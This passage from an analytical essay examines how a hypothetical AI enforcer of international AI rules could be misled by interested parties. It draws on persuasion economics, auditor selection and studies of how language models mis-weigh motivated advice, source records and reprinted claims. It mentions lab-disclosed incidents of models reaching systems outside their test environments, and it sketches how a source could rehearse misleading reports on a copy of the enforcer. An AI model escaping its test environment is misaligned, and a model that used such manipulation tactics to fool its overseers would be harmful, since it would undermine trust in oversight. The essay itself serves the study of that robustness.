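The enforcer could also make its response less abrupt. The designer profits from pushing the probability of a breach just over a threshold, so it would gain nothing if the response rose in proportion to that probability. Suppose the enforcer shut down a share of a laboratory's chips equal to the probability of a breach. Whatever test the rival designed, the average shutdown would be 20%, because the posterior has to average 0.2. But innocent laboratories would regularly lose part of their computing power, and some violations, such as releasing a virus, don't allow a proportionate response.

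Kamenica and Gentzkow's second example concerns a graded decision of this kind. A politician sets a policy somewhere on a scale and wants it to match the facts. A lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the policy the facts support and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist does best to commission a fully revealing study if the facts get more than half the weight and no study if they get less than half, so a slanted study is never the best choice.

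They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real lobbyists may have different payoffs from the one in the example. An enforcer that makes yes-or-no decisions fits the last explanation, because a threshold makes a slanted test worthwhile.

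### Whether the designer reports every result

The prosecutor's success depends on the judge believing that the report is complete. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption but argue that it is reasonable in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before enrolling anyone.

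Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome stays the same even if the designer may conceal results, as long as the judge knows which test the designer chose and can verify whatever the designer does say. This is another case of unraveling, and it fails if the judge doesn't know which tests took place, as when the rival government hid 19 of its 20 tests.

Sometimes the designer can tamper with the report itself. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this possibility for official reports. In one of its examples, a central bank either publishes the report it promised or, with some probability, releases whatever message the country's leader wants. A firm deciding how much to invest sees the message but can't tell whether the leader chose it.

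In the running example, suppose the rival government can sometimes replace the test's result with an alarm, and the enforcer knows how often this happens. If the government does so in 3% of cases, it can compensate by designing a test that itself flags only about 3.4% of innocent laboratories. Alarms are then just convincing enough for the enforcer to act on, and it still intervenes in 25 cases out of 100. If the government replaces more than 6.25% of results, more than one innocent laboratory in 16 will face an alarm even if the test is perfect. The likelihood ratio then falls below 16, and the enforcer never acts.

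An interested group may want assessors whom nobody can pressure. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that someone who designs a test and has its results reported honestly gains at least as much as they would from any other form of communication with the same rational decision-maker. A government that could forge results might do better to hire a scrupulous laboratory, let everyone inspect its procedures, and influence only the design of the test. An assessor's honesty gives an enforcer reason to trust the results, but it does not show that the question was chosen fairly.

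### Volume and complexity

In the cases so far, the enforcer could understand the test. Human regulators often receive more technical material than they can examine properly, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that this can itself be a source of influence. She calls this "information capture", which is narrower than informational capture as defined here. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as regulated parties gaining control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A company can afford to write a thousand pages of engineering analysis that a small agency may be unable to check and a public interest group may be unable to answer.

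An AI enforcer could presumably read a thousand pages in minutes, so length would be less of an obstacle than it is for human reviewers. That speed helps most when a flaw is visible in the text, and checking the contents could still be slow. Suppose a laboratory submits 400 simulations to show that its model is safe, four of them contain a serious flaw, and the enforcer has enough computing power to rerun 20. If it chooses them at random, it has about an 81% chance of missing all four flaws. The enforcer could choose more cleverly and punish the laboratory for any flaw it found, but the laboratory can also use AI to produce more simulations.

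Tran and colleagues looked at how much evidence different groups supply to US AI regulators. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. The study covered 40 dockets from 10 agencies, all strongly related to AI and followed by a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

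They then used a language model to extract every citation and checked the results against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. For each comment, they recorded who had submitted it and whether it cited research articles, laws, government documents or websites. They compared groups statistically, holding comment length constant.

Businesses' comments to the agencies contained fewer citations than comments of the same length from every other kind of organisation, but more than those from individuals.

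| Who submitted the comment | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |

The gap was widest for research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of businesses' comments cited their own work at least once, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55% of all self-citations. Of businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, though Tran and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

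They find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that companies overwhelm regulators with references. It tests Wagner's claim about volume only indirectly, because the comparison holds length constant and leaves out attached reports, where a long technical analysis would usually be. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, so a lower rate per comment doesn't necessarily mean that they supplied less evidence overall.

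Separating businesses from trade associations can also mislead, because the associations often speak for the same companies. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, but a company might leave the detailed legal argument to its association and write a short, general comment of its own.

A count of citations also misses evidence that has no published source. A laboratory might tell an agency that a proposed safety test would delay every release by six months, based on internal records that nobody else has seen. That claim contains no citation, but it could influence the agency more than ten references to public research. Businesses may cite less because they know firsthand what outsiders have to look up. The study did not examine what the citations were for or whether any affected a decision.

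Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence policy in 2024 work. Tran and colleagues cite it to support the concern that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated companies are often best placed to produce. They also credit it with showing the importance of the demand for evidence, meaning what regulators look for and use. The two pieces of work are compatible because companies could supply few citations in public comments and still have great influence if officials turn to them for explanations, in meetings or through lobbying, that the dockets do not record.

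Even the public record can mislead readers about influence. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they had rejected, apparently to protect the rule in court. An AI enforcer that explained its decisions at length might do the same, so readers couldn't measure a source's influence by counting mentions of it.

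### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

Six AI companies have agreed to pay for outside assessments of their safety controls. Their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

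The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

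These audits assess a company's controls, not whether it has broken an international rule, and they are not evidence for an enforcer. But an enforcer would probably receive something similar. The company hires the auditor, and the standards are internal. Mascellino reports that the companies will also meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. If auditors measure the controls against standards that the companies wrote, an honest auditor could confirm that a company meets a weak one. As in the prosecutor's method, the company would choose the test and somebody else would truthfully report the result.

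Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the deal for a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai's company sells accredited assessments of this kind and could gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, so this is also evidence from an interested party.

Choosing the auditor can matter even if every auditor is honest and the enforcer knows how good each one is. Suppose a strict auditor catches 90% of laboratories that have broken a rule, a lenient one catches 30%, and neither ever accuses an innocent laboratory. A guilty laboratory has a 10% chance of a clean report from the strict auditor and a 70% chance from the lenient one, so it hires the lenient one. If a rival's evidence has already put the probability of a breach at exactly 0.8, a clean report from the lenient auditor lowers it to 0.74. The report is weak evidence, with a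 likelihood ratio of 0.7, but it is enough to keep the enforcer from acting.

An enforcer might learn something from a laboratory's choice of auditor. An innocent laboratory would have reason to prefer the strict auditor, whose clean report is far more convincing and would lower the probability of guilt from 0.8 to 0.29. But an innocent laboratory might also choose the lenient auditor because it was cheaper, or because the strict one wanted access to trade secrets. The more often that happens, the less an enforcer can infer about guilt from the choice of the lenient auditor.

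Payment can also change how an auditor behaves. An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the next contract, and a few cancelled contracts could lead auditors across the profession to soften their findings, even if nobody offers a bribe. However, directors may want to know about a dangerous fault before it harms the company, and some of the signatories have published embarrassing facts. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Researchers have also run trials in which someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor. Under that arrangement, the laboratory in the last example could not choose its auditor, but it might still influence the standard.

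## How current language models weigh interested sources

A slanted dossier does less damage when its reader knows how much to discount it. In the economic models of persuasion, the reader can do this perfectly. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it. None of the language models tested is an enforcer, and most of the tests involve shopping, code or invented people, but the tasks have a good deal in common with weighing a government's accusation.

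### Advice from someone with a motive

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a guessing game. Two players looked at images of coloured circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. The second player had harder images with the same answers, and could revise each guess after seeing a number from the first player. This number was either deliberate advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player had "spied". As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further towards the first player's number when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it.

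In a second experiment, models heard recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, who combined four relationships to the listener with four payments for making the recommendation. Wu and colleagues asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how tempting the payment was, and how good the recommended option seemed. They compared the last answer with the prediction of a Bayesian formula based on the first two. The formula assumes that a speaker cares about

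λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ is 0 for a completely selfish speaker and 1 for a completely altruistic one. A stranger who earns $1,000 for recommending an investment would do so whether or not it was any good, so the listener should learn little from the recommendation.

Four large models followed the formula closely. Their correlations with its predictions ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations for small models ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. Models trained to reason at length before answering also had lower correlations than the four large ones, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

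The good results didn't carry over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the large models similar questions. The correlation was never above 0.19 and was sometimes slightly negative. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31. Length may be part of the problem, since the formula generally fitted the answers better for short transcripts.

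The models' opinions of a product correlated only weakly with their opinions of who was promoting it. This doesn't prove the models were gullible, because nobody measured how good the products were, and the models could as easily have been too harsh as too generous. A dossier for an enforcer would probably look more like the transcripts than like the simple examples with a stated payment. It might contain 200 pages of satellite analysis and no reminder that the government behind it competes with the accused.

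### Following bad advice

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried real malware, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change out of four that repaired a security flaw. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5, the right answer and secretly instructed it to send suggestions that would either help or mislead the models being tested.

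Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, but they varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious suggestions and 0.54 for helpful ones. The models could therefore often tell good advice from bad when asked, but they didn't reliably use that ability when choosing what to do. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training models to please users has made them too trusting, but they didn't test this explanation.

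Their remedy separates the judgement from the persuasion. One request extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. A formula then updates λ, here an estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. If the rating is *v*, the formula treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of that rating from a helpful adviser and the remainder as its likelihood from a malicious one. It applies Bayes' rule and then moves only part of the way to the result:

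new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |*v*| × (Bayesian posterior − old λ)

When the two disagree, the model follows the adviser only if λ is higher than the model's estimated success rate without help. Suppose that rate is 0.7 and the model rates a suggestion at −0.5. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.25, and the formula moves λ a quarter of the way there, to 0.44, so the model keeps its own choice. A rating of +0.5 would raise λ only to 0.56, which is still too low. In a task with a single decision, the model would need to rate a suggestion at about 0.9 to follow it.

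The table combines the average effects that Robinson and colleagues report. The simple warning was that the recommendation might be manipulative and that the model should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct.

| Protection | Change in success with malicious advice | Change in success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Simple warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
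| Bayesian correction | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

The correction removes most of both the damage and the benefit of advice. With these settings, models do almost as well as they would with no adviser. That is reasonable for models that can solve most of the tasks alone, since bad advice can hurt their performance more than good advice can improve it.

An enforcer would often have less evidence than a model choosing between four code changes. The model can read all four, but an enforcer that receives a report of a hidden data centre may have no other evidence. Its success rate without help would be low, so under the formula it should listen to the source. It would also struggle to rate the report, because rating a suggestion requires judging it independently.

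### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

Models can also notice that one source has a better track record without using that fact to weigh its claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios, some of which had two sources that contradicted each other. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. They asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and counted how often the model's choice changed with them.

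If two sources differ only in their track records, a reader should side with the one that has the better record. When a source that is right seven times in eight contradicts one that is right half the time, the odds are 7 to 1 that the first is correct. Swapping their records should then reverse the reader's choice every time, an effect of 100 points. Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice as the correct one, because other features of a scenario can matter too.

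They also varied whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or a single one, and which report appeared first. The table shows the size of these effects for seven of the models in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate origins | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point | 0 points |
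| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points | 1 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 point | 9 points | 44 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points | 8 points |

Nearly all of these models could identify the better source, but some then ignored the difference in quality. So asking an enforcer whether a government has a poor record would reveal very little about how it treats that government's reports. Tests with a clear answer could also miss the problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the dispute, the stronger models were right at least 97% of the time, regardless of how they had handled the uncertain cases.

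The order effect for Qwen3.5-27B is especially worrying for an enforcer because a source can often choose when to file, and the order of reports is usually no evidence of which one is true.

These habits can change. Zhang and colleagues also tested three Qwen models by repeating the relevant facts just before the decision, arranging them by source, or adding a general rule for weighing evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating the facts raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26. Arranging them made no further difference, but adding the rule raised it to 64. In a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, the effect stayed below 1 point in every test. The larger models evidently needed to be told how to use what they had already recognised, though nobody has shown that the same instructions would work on other companies' models.

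### Copies mistaken for confirmation

Two intelligence reports that rest on one informant should count roughly as one. Some language models instead give a claim more weight when it is repeated, even by reports that share a source.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or event, each attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. The models' answers generally favored information from governments over newspapers, and from newspapers over individuals. That ranking may be sensible for when a building was built, but governments would be among the most interested parties in an enforcer's cases.

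Repetition could reverse the ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same table from the same social media user twice, the models preferred it to a government's table. When they named two different users above a single table, the models mostly still preferred the government's. The models should have given more weight to the second user, who might be another witness, than to the repetition, which added no evidence. Telling them to ignore simple repetition helped, but often not enough. Further training one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. All of these models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them look worse.

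Copies of a news story usually appear in different outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how four models judged 80 false claims about invented people. A model saw either one report, three identical reprints from different outlets, or the same reprints with a note that all three came from one wire story.

| Model | Lies accepted after one report | After three reprints | After three reprints with the note |
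|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks best, because reprints did not significantly change its verdicts and it accepted no lies when given the note.

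However, with the note Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and Gemini had accepted 64% of the lies after a single report with no note, so it seems to have read the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. When Metales and colleagues showed it three reports in different words and labelled them rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, even though it had no way to check the label. If an enforcer behaved like this, a laboratory could weaken genuine evidence against itself by persuading the enforcer that several witnesses had copied one another.

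Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into real news articles, used software to group articles that seemed to derive from one another, and showed the model one report per group. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for reprints and from 67% to 14% for articles that an AI had rewritten. When the rewriting AI also invented extra details, phi4 still accepted 34%. The filter reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points. The result for reprints somewhat overstates how well the filter works, because the same software had selected those articles.

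The filter did nothing against two sources that agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately. It also recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had independently reworked the same material. An intelligence agency that adds its own analysis to an ally's tip would produce a similarly reworked report, so the enforcer might well count the tip twice.

### Motives and methods

An enforcer that receives a tip from an insider should consider whether the insider has a grudge. In Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models read about a physician who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services that were never provided. Across ten models from several developers, the models' ratings attributed more concern for others, less self-interest and less wish to harm the colleague to the physician than people's ratings did.

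Wu and Shi also compared written explanations of a similar case at an insurance company. Depending on how the employee responded, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned one in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, that figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

The employee and the physician are fictional, so they have no true motives, and people may simply be too cynical about them. A spiteful report can also be true. But an informant with a grudge is unlikely to mention it, and a model that considers malice only when given a reason for it would need someone else to supply that reason.

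Models may also struggle to judge whether a piece of research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. It estimated that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

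This matters for an enforcer because a laboratory might propose its own safety test, and the enforcer would have to decide whether the test was good. The evidence is fairly indirect, because the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and none of the proposals came from a party trying to protect itself. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post also objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used very little text to think and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

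### Many copies, one set of mistakes

Human inspectors don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading report has a 10% chance of fooling any one inspector, and five inspectors judge it independently, then decide by majority vote. The chance that it fools a majority is below 1%. If five identical copies of an AI read the same report, it will generally fool either all of them or none, so the chance stays at about 10%.

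Randomness in how a model produces answers will make the copies differ a little. This helps with borderline cases, where one copy might say yes and another no, but it doesn't help much if all the copies learned the same bad habit in training, such as counting reprints of one report as separate sources.

An enforcer that combined different models would be safer, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Eleven of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and repetition swayed all 13. Wu and Shi found the same charitable view of whistleblowers in models from competing companies. But the models in Zhang and colleagues' test had very different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 gave a lot of weight to whether reports had separate origins and little to the sources' records, while Kimi-K2.6 did roughly the reverse. Combining those two might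 catch some errors that either would miss, if the system had a way to decide which to trust when they disagreed.

An error is also more useful to a source when every copy of the enforcer shares it. If a company finds wording that reassures the enforcer, it can use that wording in every filing and pass it on to its allies. Learning how to impress one human inspector is less useful, because a different inspector may come the next year.

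### Writing for a known reader

Companies already write for machines. Investors increasingly use software to read the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with their regulator. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of a company's readership was automated from how often machines downloaded its filings and whether its investors used AI. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and toned down language that algorithms would score as negative.

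The best evidence that companies changed their wording because of machine readers comes from timing. In 2011, the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, which investors' software could use to score a company's tone. Cao and colleagues' 2020 working paper, an early version of the study, found that companies avoided words that algorithms treat as negative more than words listed as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. The published version finds a similar response to BERT, a language model released in 2018.

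Managers seem to have adjusted their voices as well. In the working paper, software that analyses emotion in speech scored managers at companies with many machine readers as more positive and excited.

These findings don't show that companies lied or left out facts. A company that replaces a gloomy word with a neutral one may be reporting exactly the same loss. The study also covers only simple word lists and an early language model, which are easier to influence through word choice than a system that can interpret the whole filing. Still, companies changed their filings once they knew roughly how the software evaluated them, without having to tamper with the software. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can lead to manipulation and collusion.

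A source that could run a copy of the enforcer in private would have a much bigger advantage. Suppose again that a misleading report has a 10% chance of fooling the enforcer, and that a laboratory can test 50 versions on its copy, with independent chances of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, and the laboratory then submits only that version. This is the same trick as running 20 tests and reporting one alarm, except that the laboratory is selecting among descriptions of the evidence. The enforcer would see one well-written report and could not tell how many drafts came before it.

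Keeping the enforcer's model secret would make it harder for a source to rehearse. But the source could still practise on a similar public model, which would work to the extent that the two models behave alike, and it could learn from the enforcer's past rulings. Secrecy would also give states less reason to trust the enforcer, because they couldn't examine it.

Hidden instructions aimed at AI readers are a separate problem, closer to hacking.

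### Would a more capable enforcer do better?

Many of these percentages are already out of date. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released in 2024. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards, and nobody would put it in charge of a treaty. Robinson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested much more recent models, but an enforcer of the kind in the night-watchman proposal would be far more capable than any of these.

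Some of these failures look like ones a better model would avoid. If three reports are plainly labeled in a file as coming from one wire story, treating them as one report is not difficult. In Wu and colleagues' controlled test, larger models were better than small ones at discounting paid advice. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' records perfectly, while the older GPT-5.4 barely used them.

Greater general ability does not seem to fix every weakness, though. In the same test, the effect of separate origins fell from 70 points in GPT-5.4 to less than 1 in GPT-6 Sol. When Zhang and colleagues asked about origins in a different way, the effect was 75 points in GPT-5.4 and 42 in GPT-6 Sol. The three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models recognised the better source almost every time, but swapping the records changed each model's choices by at most 4 points. Robinson and colleagues found no significant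 relationship between how well a model did a task alone and how well it did with malicious advice, although 18 combinations of model and task are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Other problems would remain even for a perfect reasoner. If two governments invent a story together and write it up separately, their reports may contain no sign that they did so. A test that a rival designs to be just convincing enough will work even on an enforcer that understands it completely. Sources would also have better AI, so the enforcer's opponents might improve as quickly as the enforcer.

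These experiments also don't test how models respond to missing evidence. The advisers gave bad advice and the news reports contained lies, but no source made only true statements while withholding other evidence. People often aren't suspicious enough when a source leaves something out. Language models might do better because they were trained on a great deal of writing about selective reporting, but the results on sources' records suggest that they could explain the problem and still fail to allow for it.

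Builders could test an AI enforcer more thoroughly than a human one. They could give it thousands of invented cases, swap the names of the accuser and the accused, and measure how much its decisions changed. Zhang and colleagues asked each model 24,000 separate questions, far more than any human inspector would agree to answer. The builders would need to repeat the tests after every update, since two models from the same company, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, weigh evidence in almost opposite ways.

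## Hearing parties with opposed interests

An enforcer that misses what a source left out might still learn of it from the source's opponent. Courts rely on this, and so do people who defend free speech on the grounds that open argument exposes falsehoods. An AI enforcer could let an accused laboratory respond to a rival government's dossier, and let the government respond to the laboratory's tests.

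Hearing from parties with opposed interests brings out the truth only if, for each important fact, someone who knows it wants the enforcer to know it too. That party must have thought the fact worth the effort of finding, be able to prove it, and not have agreed with the other side to keep quiet. The enforcer must then judge what it hears on the merits.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a 1986 theoretical result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If evidence is verifiable and, whatever the truth is, at least one informed party wants it known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

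Suppose a government runs 20 tests on a laboratory and submits only the one that raised an alarm. If the laboratory has the full record, it will submit the other 19 results, and the case against it will collapse. The enforcer then doesn't have to work out what the government's silence means, as it would if the government were its only source. But if the laboratory never learns that the other tests took place, it can't submit their results, however strong its interest in the truth.

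### Paying advocates to search

Evidence often has to be found before anyone can disclose it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares two advocates who have opposite interests with one neutral investigator. In their model, searching takes effort that nobody else can observe, and pay can depend only on the final decision. The two advocates do better because they either find more evidence or cost less.

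In an invented example, an incriminating record and an exculpatory record about a laboratory each exist with a probability of one half, independently of each other. A search for either record costs 1 unit and always finds the record if it exists. The enforcer intervenes if it receives only the incriminating record and clears the laboratory if it receives only the exculpatory one. If it receives both or neither, it keeps monitoring.

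If the enforcer paid a neutral investigator only for reaching a clear verdict, an investigator who had found the incriminating record would have no reason to look for the exonerating one, because finding it would cancel the verdict and the payment. If the enforcer also paid for a verdict of "keep monitoring", an investigator could collect the payment without investigating.

The enforcer could hire one advocate for each side and pay 4 units for a win. The accuser wins if the incriminating record exists and the exculpatory one doesn't, which has a probability of one quarter. The accuser's expected pay is therefore 1 unit, just enough to cover the search, and the defender's is the same. Both searches take place, and the enforcer pays no more on average than they cost.

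This argument is weaker for AI investigators, which could log every step of a search and might not need payment at all. It applies better to the governments and companies that would supply most of the evidence, but the enforcer doesn't set their rewards. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) notes that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments based on the outcome. It instead studies experts who have their own stakes and can hide what they find. There, adding an opposed expert can leave the decision-maker less informed, because each expert may search less when the other is also searching.

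### Two biased experts and two questions

Hearing opposed parties can sometimes help an AI enforcer even if neither can prove its claims. A single biased source can credibly send only vague warnings, but *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two biased experts can usually reveal everything they know if the decision has more than one part.

Suppose the enforcer has to set two restrictions on a laboratory, one on its chips and one on its staff, and the right levels are 5 and 3. Government A wants both to be 1 unit stricter than that. Government B wants the first to be 1 unit stricter and the second 1 unit laxer. A has no reason to lie about the gap between the two levels, because its bias doesn't affect the gap. B likewise has no reason to lie about their total. The enforcer can therefore take the gap of 2 from A and the total of 8 from B, and calculate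 that the levels should be 5 and 3.

The enforcer has to know which way each government leans. If A secretly wanted the first restriction to be 2 units stricter and the second 1 unit stricter, it would report a gap of 3. The enforcer would then set the levels at 5.5 and 2.5, which is informational capture.

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's idea on people, who had to pick the one correct point out of 129,600. In the easiest version, each expert was unbiased on one of the two issues, so the decision-maker could follow the unbiased expert on each. Just under a quarter of choices were exactly right, and many more were close. This success disappeared when each expert's bias involved both issues, as in the example above. The experts exaggerated in predictable ways, but the decision-makers treated each issue separately and missed what they could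 have learned by combining the reports.

An AI enforcer could presumably do the algebra. The harder problem is that its main question, whether a laboratory broke a limit, has only one part. Two governments biased in the same direction would also give it too little information, however many issues were in dispute.

### When rivals reveal less

Competition can also make parties more secretive. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Each can run a test that tells consumers whether its drug will suit them. Half of consumers always buy the more promising drug, while the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well.

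Each company sells to 25% of consumers if neither runs the test, and to 34% if both do, because some of the cautious consumers start buying. But a company that runs the test alone falls to 20% while its rival rises to 40%, since most consumers learn that the tested drug is wrong for them. So neither company runs the test, although a cartel would have run both tests. If each could test the other's drug, both would, and consumers would learn everything.

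Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can't produce strictly less information than collusion, whatever the parties want, if each party acting alone could always raise the total information to any higher level the whole group could reach. Where this condition fails, collusion will be more informative for some sets of preferences.

AI laboratories don't meet this condition. Each can test its own unreleased models and prevent others from doing so, so inviting a second laboratory to a hearing might make both more guarded. Letting each laboratory's experts test the other's models would help, but it would also expose trade secrets.

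The order of submissions can matter too. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that all parties act at the same time. If parties take turns, one may hold back a fact it would like known because it expects the other to respond with something more damaging. An enforcer could avoid this by setting one deadline for both sides, although each would then need a later chance to reply.

### Shared secrets and absent victims

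Milgrom and Roberts's result doesn't apply when everyone who knows a fact would rather hide it. For example, every leading laboratory might know that a standard safety test misses a certain danger, but also benefit from the test. The enforcer would then learn no more about the danger from five laboratories than from one, even if the five compete fiercely for customers.

Rivals may also protect each other. Suppose the United States and China have both exceeded the limit on training runs, and each can prove that the other did. Each gains 3 units if the other is punished and loses 5 if it is punished itself. In a single encounter, each would report the other, because reporting adds 3 whatever the other does, and both would end up with a loss of 2. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can threaten to report the other in return, and both may stay silent. They need no secret agreement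 to do this, so there might be no agreement for the enforcer to discover.

The people in danger may want the truth known but have no means of finding it. Suppose a secret training run imposes an expected harm worth $10 on each of 100 million people, and finding proof of it would cost $1 million. To the group, the proof is worth a thousand times its cost, but no individual would pay for it. Meanwhile, a laboratory that expects to make $200 million from the run can easily spend $1 million defending it.

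Even if both sides turn up, one may have a better advocate. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, describes experiments conducted with David Lillis on how easily arguments sway AI judges. They took appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which human judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying quality wrote a total of 1,200 arguments for both sides, according to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). Other models then judged the cases.

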